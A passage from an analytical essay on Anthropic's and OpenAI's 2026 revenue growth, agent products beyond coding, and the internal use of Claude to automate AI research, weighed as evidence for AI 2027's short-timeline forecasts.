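| OpenAI | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Combined | 10.4 | 18.3 | 27.0 |
| Combined increase | – | 7.8 | 8.7 |

Together, the two companies added slightly more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, though their combined growth rate slowed from 75 to 48 percent. If demand for AI had run out, the combined increase in revenue should have shrunk. The companies' totals are not strictly comparable because they count cloud sales differently.

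Customers switching to OpenAI could explain all or only part of Anthropic's slowdown, depending on what Anthropic would otherwise have earned. Anthropic needed another $1.4 billion in the third quarter to add as much revenue as it had in the second. OpenAI's quarterly increase was $2.3 billion larger than its previous one, so switching could account for the whole $1.4 billion. But to grow by 144 percent again, Anthropic would have needed another $11 billion, which is more than OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter.

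Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also thinks that competition mattered. He says that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical quality for a while, and that people disliked several versions of its Opus model while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. PitchBook expected Claude Code to be harder to replace because companies build it into their automated systems for testing and releasing software. The rapid fall in Anthropic's share of spending in OpenRouter's data suggests otherwise.

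Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's growth in the quarter by only about five percentage points. Nolan links them to possible pressure from cheaper competitors. The figure may understate the effect of price competition because it excludes revenue lost when customers move to cheaper models.

赵 gives this explanation more weight. He cites an index on which Anthropic's token prices had reached a record low, and data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, which showed AI use growing while spending stayed flat at best. Ramp's customers can't be typical of the whole market, since combined revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI rose by nearly half over the quarter. The data could still describe smaller firms that switch readily to open models, which anyone can download and run.

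Anthropic says in its filing that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 must therefore run two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before. Opus 5.5 was the newest model when Anthropic filed in October, so most of this effect would come after the third quarter.

Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter. Many offices are quiet in August, which would reduce usage-priced revenue sooner than subscription revenue. Anthropic's growth also slowed between the second and third quarters of 2025, from about 110 to 76 percent. It fell further, to 48 percent, in the autumn, which a summer lull wouldn't explain. One earlier summer is too little evidence to separate seasonal effects from everything else that affects a young company.

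Competition explains more of the pattern than the other accounts because it fits both OpenAI's acceleration and Anthropic's slowdown. It doesn't explain why combined percentage growth fell. Some slowdown was probably inevitable, since if Anthropic had kept growing 144 percent a quarter, its annual revenue would have passed $1 trillion within about a year.

### October and November

Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. This 14 percent increase was larger than the increase over August and September combined. The investor Gavin Baker had already said in mid-October that growth was accelerating, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and on October 28 Mowshowitz had predicted a recovery.

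Two more months of growth at October's pace would bring Anthropic's run rate to about $105 billion by the end of the year. At the August and September pace, it would reach $88 billion. Anthropic did not promise that the faster growth would last, and the same filing warned that growth might slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

October's growth makes it unlikely that demand for Anthropic's products had stopped growing. It fits both a seasonal dip and the view that customers move to whichever company has the better model. OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion from September to the end of November. Anthropic's growth therefore recovered at about the time OpenAI's stalled, the reverse of what happened over the summer.

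Lower prices didn't prevent the recovery either. If many customers had switched to Opus 5.5 by then, they must have given Claude much more work for revenue to rise by 14 percent. But Anthropic's October figure covers all its products, so faster growth in other work could still have hidden a plateau in coding.

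## Revenue from agents that do other work

FutureSearch's path to $100 billion required four kinds of agent besides software engineers: assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers and researchers. Companies now sell products of all four kinds, but the revenue traceable to them is much smaller than the revenue from coding. Some of it goes to business-software companies such as Salesforce rather than the model developers.

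### Assistants and replacement workers

An assistant gets its tasks from a particular employee, who checks the results and is responsible for them. The employer needs one assistant for each employee who wants one, so revenue from assistants depends on how many employees the employer has. A replacement agent gets its tasks directly from the employer or the employer's customers, and the employer needs fewer hours of human labor for the same output.

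One way to tell a replacement agent from an assistant is that the replacement agent would carry on working if the employee left and nobody filled the post, while the assistant would have nothing to do.

FutureSearch similarly distinguished enterprise software from agents, but it counted personal assistants as agents. Even if agent revenue in its projection were large, then, not all of it would come from agents that replace workers.

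### Personal assistants

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which subscribers could use inside ChatGPT for tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. According to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, about 4 million paying users tried it each week at its peak, around the launch. That was 11 percent of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly. A few months later, the agent's weekly paying users had dropped below 1 million.

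A person familiar with the product told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a web browser. This is weak evidence about what later assistants could earn, since the product might have failed because it was slow or unreliable. But it shows that offering an agent to tens of millions of paying customers isn't enough to make them use it.

Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so the drop in use would not have directly reduced OpenAI's revenue. An assistant included in a subscription earns extra money only if people subscribe, stay or upgrade because of it.

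### How OpenAI's forecast for agents changed

Early in 2025, OpenAI forecast about $3 billion in revenue from agents that year. It later cut the forecast to $1.4 billion while use of ChatGPT Agent was falling, according to The Information.

Mordi, writing for a small AI news site, says that in the third quarter of 2025 OpenAI also lowered its longer-term forecasts for agents and raised those for ChatGPT subscriptions. The article gives no amounts. The direction of the changes matches The Information's report, but the article is weak evidence by itself.

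| Forecast made in | Agents | Total revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $3 billion in 2025, about $28 billion in 2029 | $174 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $1.4 billion in 2025, later years reportedly lower | about $200 billion |
| 2026 | no figure | $284 billion |

By 2026 OpenAI was counting on advertising for much of its growth. The Information reports that the $284 billion includes $102 billion from ads. The ad revenue is larger than the entire increase since the autumn forecast, although earlier forecasts already included some income from free users. OpenAI also expected tens of millions of subscribers to move to ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. The claim that OpenAI lowered its forecasts for agents and raised those for subscriptions therefore fits 2025 better than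 2026.

OpenAI may have cut its agent forecast partly by moving some of the revenue into another category. In early 2025 it already planned to build Operator, its web-browsing agent, more deeply into ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. Once an agent is part of a ChatGPT plan, OpenAI could reasonably count the whole fee as subscription revenue, which would lower the agent forecast even if demand hadn't changed. The collapse in ChatGPT Agent's use suggests that at least part of the cut reflected weaker demand, but how much was reclassification is unknown.

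The new forecast was also less than half of the $3 billion a year that SoftBank alone had planned to spend on OpenAI's agents. SoftBank must have spent less than planned in 2025, or OpenAI must have counted some of SoftBank's spending elsewhere.

Even under the lower forecast, OpenAI was not behind FutureSearch's path. If agent revenue had grown steadily along that path, it would have reached only about $1.1 billion in 2025, because most of the growth comes later. OpenAI had missed its own, more ambitious plan for the year.

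### Customer service

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers. Its agent platform, Agentforce, handles customer service and other work. Agentforce has the longest series of published revenue figures of any product in this section.

| Quarter ending | Agentforce ARR | Products included |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | just over $0.5 billion | Agentforce |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | Agentforce |
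| July 2026 | over $1.5 billion | Agentforce, Slackbot, Headless 360 and other AI products |

The October figure comes from Salesforce (2025), the April figure from The Next Web's *Salesforce acquires Fin, the Intercom-born support-AI firm, for $3.6bn*, and the July figure from Salesforce (2026). Slackbot is an assistant in Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat program. Headless 360 lets customers reach Salesforce through other companies' AI tools.

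Agentforce's revenue more than doubled in the six months to April, then grew by about 25 percent in the next quarter. The 25 percent includes whatever the newly added products contributed, so growth under the old definition must have been slower. At $1.5 billion, Agentforce would provide about 3 percent of Salesforce's revenue.

Salesforce gave no Agentforce ARR in its headline results for the quarter to October 2026. It reported that agents completed 7.2 billion "Agentic Work Units", up from 3.2 billion in the previous quarter, but the count now includes work by Fin and Qualified, two businesses it has acquired. Dividing a quarter of the July ARR by the work units for the quarter to July gives about 12 cents a unit, so a unit is probably a small step in a task. Work units therefore can't be treated as completed cases or used to measure how much labor the agents save.

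Some of the partners that sell and install Salesforce's software had seen little money from Agentforce. The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed partners in the United States, Europe and Asia. A third had seen a strong rise in interest, with trials and first purchases, but none yet thought Agentforce was driving orders, according to ChannelNews' *Salesforce accélère avec Agentforce mais les partenaires attendent encore les retombées*. Partners don't see every sale, so the survey doesn't contradict the ARR, but it suggests that large installations were still rare.

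Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy Fin, a customer service company formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce's announcement describes Fin's main product as an agent that resolves complex queries from start to finish. Verdict reports that Fin has more than 30,000 customers and claims over $400 million in ARR. The ARR figure covers the whole company, including software used by human support staff.

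The agent's workload gives a rough estimate of its share of Fin's revenue. Fin says the agent resolves 76 percent of queries without a human, according to Quartz (2026). Rallies' *Salesforce to Pay $3.6 Billion for Fin’s AI Agent Achieving 76% Resolution*, a weaker source, puts the workload at 2 million queries a week. Together, these figures imply about 79 million resolved queries a year. At a hypothetical price of $1 each, they would bring in $79 million, a fifth of Fin's ARR. The agent would have to earn about $5 per resolved query to account for all of Fin's ARR.

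OpenAI and Anthropic may receive little of this money. Fin runs its agent on its own model, Apex. But Claude is Slack's default AI model, according to 杨's *Salesforce大涨！“软件末日”终结*, so some of what Salesforce earns from Slackbot presumably goes to Anthropic, and the two companies' AI revenues overlap. FutureSearch's path assigned customer service revenue to the leading model developer, but a specialist with its own customers and software may keep most of it.

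### A support agent paid by the case

Under per-case pricing, the supplier charges for each problem its agent settles without passing it to an employee. Because the bill depends on completed work, this looks like the clearest case of agents replacing employees.

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 queries a month and its agent resolves 7,600 of them. At $1 a case, the shop pays the agent's supplier $7,600. FutureSearch's figures imply that an American support worker earns about $40,000 a year, so one who closes 10,000 cases a year costs $4 a case in salary. The supplier would then collect a quarter of what workers would earn for resolving the same number of cases.

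The agent probably resolves the easier queries, so the shop may save less than 76 percent of its labor. If those queries used to take an employee 4 minutes each and the remaining 2,400 take 15, the agent saves about 507 hours out of 1,107, or 46 percent. The saving is even smaller if some customers would have found the answer on a help page, or if the supplier counts a customer who gives up as a resolved case.

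The agent passes the test for replacement on the cases it settles, because it would keep settling them if an employee left. It has not taken over the support worker's whole job, which still includes the difficult cases. Whether it replaces any workers depends on how the shop uses the time saved. The shop could cut staff, answer the remaining customers faster or offer support for products that previously had none, and the supplier's revenue would be the same whichever it chose.

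### Knowledge work

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, began as a separate product and reached the web and mobile phones in July 2026 (Hale, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*, 2026). Anthropic started combining it with ordinary chat for Pro and Max subscribers in September and for large organisations in October, according to its *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). A subscriber can now ask a question and hand over a long task in the same place, for the same fee.

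Cowork has no separate revenue figure, and the merger makes a meaningful one less likely. One fee now covers both chat and agent work, as it does for Codex users on ChatGPT plans. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work has the same problem, and Sacra's count of 20 million weekly users doesn't separate office work from coding.

Enterprise spending gives a better idea of the price. Companies spend an average of less than $75 a month on each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't use Claude Code, or under $900 a year, and that includes ordinary chat. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than 11 million such users to earn $10 billion a year from them. The average is far below the $2,000 a month once reported for even a simple agent.

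Anthropic evidently sees room for much more. Its filing describes a $40 trillion market in knowledge work, the value knowledge workers created worldwide in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's September run rate of $71 billion was less than 0.2 percent of that. But the $40 trillion measures work that people do, so it is little help in estimating how much of that work an agent could do or what employers would pay for it.

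### A subscription that works overnight

The new version of Claude lets subscribers delegate longer tasks and schedule them, according to Sacra. Suppose an analyst on a $100 Max plan has Claude collect competitors' prices every night and draft a report. In the morning, she corrects two figures and sends the report to her manager.

Claude is the analyst's assistant, not her replacement, even though it works unsupervised while she sleeps. She chose the task, checks the result and answers for the mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* promises subscribers that "You keep the final say." If she left and nobody took over her subscription, the reports would stop.

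If her employer once needed four analysts for these reports and now needs one, Claude has helped to replace three people's work, but Anthropic's revenue from those analysts has halved, from $400 a month for four $100 plans to $200 for one $200 plan. When a supplier charges by the seat, replacing workers can reduce its revenue, so replacement could be more common than subscription revenue suggests. Suppliers that expect replacement have a reason to start charging by the amount of work.

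### Research for outside customers

Anthropic lists Claude Science among its specialised products. Universities and drug companies can also use general models for research and pay through ordinary subscriptions or the API, so revenue from a dedicated research product would include only part of their spending on AI for research.

The $20,000 monthly price reported in 2025 for a "PhD-level" research agent is $240,000 a year. FutureSearch's salary figures imply that the average American R&D worker earns about $115,000. The agent would have to do the work of more than two such workers to pay for itself, before counting the time someone spends checking its results. That is possible if it reads papers or runs simulations around the clock. But charging for the agent by completed case would be hard, since months of good research can end in a negative result.

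Safety rules may also keep this market small for a while. Sacra notes that Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1, a version of its Fable 5.1 model with different safeguards, to trusted programs for cybersecurity and life sciences.

### Signs of replacement in prices and contracts

| | Assistant | Replacement agent |
|---|---|---|
| The bill depends on | the number of employees | the amount of work |
| The buyer compares the price with | other software | wages or an outsourcing contract |
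| When the contract is renewed | employee seats hold steady or rise | employee seats fall while agent spending rises |
| Responsibility for mistakes | stays with the employee | passes partly to the supplier |

The first sign is weak evidence without the others. A programmer who directs Claude Code all day may run up a large per-token bill while still using the agent as an assistant. A fall in the number of seats is more informative, especially if the customer's output holds up, because it shows that fewer people are needed. But seats can also fall because a customer is shrinking or has found a cheaper supplier.

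Salesforce's new prices follow the distinction closely. Eligible plans include personal agents that act for one user, and customers who need more can upgrade to the premium Max plan. Agents that work across an organisation use Flex Credits, which customers pay for according to the work done. These details come from MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, an automatically generated summary, which also says that Flex Credit use rose nearly 150 percent from the previous quarter.

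Replacement at Salesforce would therefore show up in Flex Credits, but their growth rate means little without their value in dollars. Premium seats also grew by nearly 30 percent in the quarter, to about 6 percent of licences for Salesforce's main sales and service products. Customers are buying more expensive tools for their employees while also buying agents that aren't tied to any one employee. A fall in the total number of seats would be stronger evidence of replacement, but Salesforce's headline results don't include that number.

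### How widely companies use agents

In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40 percent of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported that their organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey defined agents as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps on their own.

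McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026, and weighted them by each country's share of world GDP. The 40 percent figure is based on 595 respondents at large organisations. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the increase is probably not due to chance alone. But respondents chose whether to answer the online survey and judged for themselves whether their employer was "scaling" anything.

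Organisations use agents for many kinds of work. In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. Organisations that are scaling agents do so in about three functions on average, calculated by adding the shares for all 11 functions and dividing by the share scaling agents in at least one.

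This survey is the best evidence here that demand for agents extends beyond coding, but its results can't be converted into revenue because it counts a company with one widely used support bot the same as a company with thousands of busy coding agents. It may also understate the use of coding agents. Asked separately about types of tool, about 20 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling software coding agents, twice the share that reported scaling agents in software engineering.

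Some of the money for coding agents may come from software budgets instead of wages. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. A company can save a lot of money this way without replacing any of its employees.

Reported job losses were also less common than respondents had expected. In 2025, 32 percent predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said that it had. For the next year, 39 percent expect a reduction. The question covers only an organisation's own headcount, so it could miss a company that replaced an outside call centre with an AI agent.

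## Automated AI research as internal use rather than sales

When a drug company rents a research agent, its payment counts as revenue for the supplier. An AI developer can also use its own agents to develop its next model. Short-timeline scenarios depend mainly on this internal use, because in them AI improves quickly once it does most of the work of improving itself. Nobody pays the developer for this work, so it appears in none of the revenue categories described so far.

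Suppose a developer's agents run experiments for a month on computing that costs $30 million, and customers would have paid $200 million for the same tokens. The developer records $30 million of research expense and no revenue. If it had hired another company's agents instead, that company would have reported $200 million in revenue, probably from its API. The developer's revenue rises only later, if the research leads to a model that customers want.

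### How OpenBrain divides its computing power

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its Agent-2 and Agent-3 models for internal use. Dean expects the leading developer to delay its releases in 2027 because its newest models speed up its own research so much. His compute forecast breaks down that developer's computing power by use, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, an AI chip widely used in 2024.

| Share of OpenBrain's computing | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
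|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Total, million H100 equivalents | 0.25 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

The AI 2027 compute forecast projects that by the end of 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, will use only 6 percent of its computing power to run about 600,000 copies of its AI as researchers. Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast, kept that share low because a larger number of AI researchers would have too little computing power left for their experiments.

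Customers' share of OpenBrain's computing falls from a third to about an eighth, but total computing grows sixtyfold, so the amount serving customers still grows more than twentyfold. Dean projects that revenue will roughly triple each year. The computing available to customers shrinks only in the last quarter of 2027, by about 10 percent from the previous quarter. Sales might keep rising even then, since more efficient models can serve more customers on fewer chips. Someone who saw only OpenBrain's revenue could easily miss that its research was being automated.

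Dean described these shares as a best guess, "not an informed forecast", but his figures for 2026 are close to Anthropic's. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27 percent went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier, and up to another 7 percent went to free access to Claude. At least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use, compared with 70 percent for the corresponding categories in Dean's estimate.

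The match is weak evidence about automation because the 66 percent includes both the work of research agents and ordinary training runs. A developer whose staff did all the research themselves would also spend heavily on training.

### Claude's internal use at customer prices

Anthropic gave a more specific measure in a November 2026 amendment to its filing, valuing its own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. According to Business Standard, this value first exceeded Anthropic's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

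Anthropic's payroll gives a rough idea of the sum in dollars. Personnel cost $1.711 billion in the third quarter, including about $1.1 billion in stock-based pay, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Excluding stock-based pay, that is about $200 million a month. Total personnel costs were slightly higher in the second quarter, so $200 million is also a reasonable guess for April.

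InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate at $30 billion early in the second quarter, and the rate reached $47 billion in late May. That is $2.5 billion a month rising to $3.9 billion, so April's revenue was probably about $3 billion. At customer prices, Anthropic's internal use that month was therefore worth about 7 percent of its sales.

The September figure is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the 250-fold growth came before April. If internal use grew at the same pace throughout, it doubled every month and so increased eightfold between January and April. The table also shows two cases with faster early growth.

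| Growth, January to April | Value in September | Compared with September revenue | Share of computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | $1.0 billion | 17% | 4% |
| 20-fold | $2.5 billion | 42% | 11% |
| 8-fold (steady pace) | $6.3 billion | 106% | 27% |

September revenue here is $5.9 billion, a twelfth of the $71 billion run rate. The last column assumes that internal use costs Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of customer price, the ratio of serving costs to revenue in the first half of the year. It compares that cost with a third of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on infrastructure and computing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts that quarterly spending at $10 billion.

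If growth was steady, then, Anthropic used more Claude in September than all its customers bought, measured at the same prices. That is possible, but the number of research agents it runs is a reason for caution. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Steady growth implies about $3.2 billion of internal use that month. To account for all of it, each agent would have had to use about $140 worth of Claude an hour, nearly as much as 50 of the $2.90 coding sessions in the earlier example.

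Either much of the growth came before April, or most of the internal use happened outside that platform. Claude also generates training data and runs evaluations for Anthropic. These jobs can use enormous numbers of tokens without an agent doing anything a researcher would call research.

### What the valuation leaves out

Customer prices are far above Anthropic's costs. April's internal use was worth $200 million at customer prices but cost about $30 million to run, at 15 cents per dollar of that value. Employees also aren't charged for their use. A researcher can have ten agents try to fix the same bug and throw away nine of the answers, which few customers would do at full price.

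It is also unclear which customer price to use. Simon Willison used a $100 subscription for Claude Code work that would have cost about $1,200 at API prices. Price cuts distort the measure in the other direction, because a task counts for 40 percent less when a new model does it for 40 percent less. The amount of work Claude did for Anthropic may therefore have grown by even more than 250-fold.

The comparison with personnel costs does not show that Claude now does as much work as the staff. An aluminium smelter can spend more on electricity than on wages even if electricity has replaced none of its workers.

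Anthropic also chose which personnel costs to count. Personnel costs including stock-based pay averaged about $620 million a month in the second quarter, three times the estimate used here. Internal use would have passed that level in June if it doubled every month, or in August in the table's 50-fold case. The choice moved the date by two to four months, which matters little for the general trend.

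A bigger problem is that the amount of use doesn't show how useful it was. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But people still have to decide what to build and check the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. It relates this to Amdahl's law, which says that when one stage of a process speeds up, the other stages limit how much faster the whole process can go.

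For example, a project might take ten days, five for writing code and five for planning and review. If Claude makes the writing 45 times faster, the project still takes just over five days. The team could produce far more code while its research went less than twice as fast.

Anthropic also points out that its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, while its headcount grew a little over fivefold. It partly credits Claude for the difference. Claude may well have helped, but a popular product sold by the token can gain customers much faster than its maker hires people, even if humans write all the code.

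### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures the automation of research directly. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

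Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new set of training data makes a model better at mathematics. At AL3 she plans the experiment, has Claude write the code for each step and corrects it along the way. At AL4 she gives Claude the question, and it sets up the training run, tests the model and reports back. At AL5 Claude would also pick the question.

Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

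Anthropic derived the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that this kind of measurement has no standard method and that having AI judge AI-generated work is risky. The boundary between levels may also exaggerate the change. If much of the work was already close to AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of it to that level. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics, so outsiders may eventually be able to check such figures.

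Anthropic's estimate of its overall pace is more cautious. In its August Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is Anthropic's judgement of itself, and it is difficult to make because the company can't observe how fast it would have worked without AI.

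The 26 percent figure is compatible with the slower overall pace. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be about 35 percent faster. To double the pace, Claude would also have to save a lot of time on the work people still direct closely.

In Dean's forecast, AI makes OpenBrain's research four times as fast in the first quarter of 2027 and ten times as fast in the second. To keep up, Anthropic would have to more than double its August speedup within about half a year.

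In an early September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Ghaffary mentions the post in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* as an update on OpenAI's pursuit of automated research.

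Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. An AI intern that finishes a three-day task after one instruction would count as AL4 on Anthropic's scale, while one that needs correcting halfway through is closer to AL3. OpenAI's claim is mainly about task length and Anthropic's index is about supervision, so comparing them doesn't show which company has automated more of its research.

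Anthropic's revenue run rate roughly quadrupled between February and August, while the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. An outsider with only the sales figures could not have inferred the rise in Claude-led research.

### Research and customers compete for computing

The chips that run research agents could serve customers instead. Anthropic says it manages its computing as a single shared resource and that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that when Claude Code became popular in 2025, Anthropic had too little computing to meet demand, so it limited free use of its products and raised some prices.

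In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. Moving five percentage points of its total computing from customers to research would have reduced the computing for customers by about 19 percent. If revenue had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have lost about $3 billion of revenue in six months. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because the company could have raised prices or cut its least valuable sales first. Still, a developer could report slower sales growth because it was automating its research faster.

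The shortage also affects how to value internal use. When all the chips are busy, Anthropic gives up sales to do research, and the customer price is a better guide to that loss than the 15 cents. But customers probably wouldn't have bought another $6 billion of Claude at full price in September, so the highest estimate in the table overstates the lost sales.

This trade-off might have contributed to Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter, when internal use was rising. It was probably not the main cause, because Anthropic was also cutting prices and giving discounts, which a company has little reason to do when it is turning customers away.

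Over a longer period, research can also increase how much a company can sell. Anthropic says it preserved its margins when it cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent with Opus 5.5, partly through better efficiency. If its own cost per task fell by as much, the same chips can now do two thirds more tasks for customers.

Competition limits how long a developer can put research ahead of sales. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so a company that kept its newest ones to itself could lose customers quickly. OpenBrain can do so because its rivals are behind. Anthropic has no such lead. In November it was still selling its new models, though it restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan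 is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Competition therefore also gives Anthropic a reason to use computing power for research as well as for customers.

Sales also help pay for computing. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, almost exactly its September run rate. Investors can cover part of this for a while. Anthropic expected its share sale and a private placement to raise about $84.6 billion after fees, which would let it favour research for longer than its revenue alone allows.

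Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year and aims to double that next year. If customers kept a 27 percent share, the computing power available to them would double too. If their share fell to the 18 percent that Dean expects for the third quarter of 2027, the computing power available to them would grow by only a third, and any sales growth beyond that would have to come from higher prices or more efficient models.

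## Whether coding revenue is evidence for short timelines

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's forecast. He thought this mattered because revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". Applied to coding, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If short timelines are right, agents should come to supply most of the leading AI company's revenue.
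2. If AI develops more slowly, that is less likely.
3. Payments for coding agents are agent revenue in the sense the scenarios meant.
4. Fast growth in coding revenue therefore makes short timelines more likely.

"More slowly" covers a wide range of futures, from one in which AI stops improving next year to one in which it takes over most programming by 2030 but people still do most other jobs.

### Was coding supposed to come first?

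*AI 2027* puts coding first. Its chapter on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, called that chapter "very on-point" in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026). It was less pleased with the chapter on mid-2026, in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together.

The revenue sketch that accompanied the story is vaguer. FutureSearch listed software engineers as one of five kinds of agent and didn't say which would sell first. It called customer service one of the largest markets open to agents, and said that even a modest share of the software engineering market would bring in substantial revenue. A reader couldn't tell from this whether two thirds of the leading company's revenue would come from five occupations or mostly from one.

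Coding-heavy revenue in 2026 therefore fits the story well but the sketch only loosely. If the exact breakdown matters little, as one of the scenario's authors said, the scenario deserves little credit for matching the mix.

A defender could reply that coding is the only one of the five that matters much at this stage. In the story, coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better models that can do other jobs. Customer service agents don't speed up AI research, so slow sales of them in 2026 would not be surprising.

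This is a good reply if the step from coding to the rest of AI research is short. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, wrote on Second Thoughts that everyone agrees full automation of AI research takes skills besides coding. Some people think automated coding would be enough to produce those skills, or that models good at coding will be nearly good enough at the rest. Someone who doubts both has little reason to give coding revenue more weight than other agent revenue.

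### Why coding might come first anyway

Tests can show within seconds that a program is wrong. An AI developer can therefore train a model on huge numbers of coding attempts and grade them automatically, and a customer can find many of the mistakes before they do any harm. A business plan, by contrast, may take years to fail, and even then people will disagree about why. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) makes this point about coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all have plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers.

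Coding is also unusually easy to hand over to an agent. The files, the error messages and the record of past changes are already on a computer, whereas an agent that takes over from an office manager has to learn things nobody wrote down. Programmers tend to try new tools early, and the people who build AI models are programmers. None of these factors depends on how soon AI will be able to do other jobs.

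Lifland had considered this possibility while working on the scenario's forecasts. *Comments on "AI 2027"* quotes him saying that progress on tasks that are easy to evaluate had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on the real world had been smaller than he expected. He added that AIs might keep improving at checkable tasks largely by trial and error instead of by general reasoning. Improvement of that kind would produce a coding boom but not much else.

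*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) discusses whether the boom of 2026 is temporary. You and Bye date the boom to late 2025, when coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. OpenAI's revenue had followed a similar pattern with ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold to $1 billion a year in 2023 and then only tripling in 2024. On this view, growth is a series of S-curves, each of which rises steeply and then levels off. The next one might begin when agents can handle large projects or do white-collar work outside coding. You and Bye don't claim to know how many are left.

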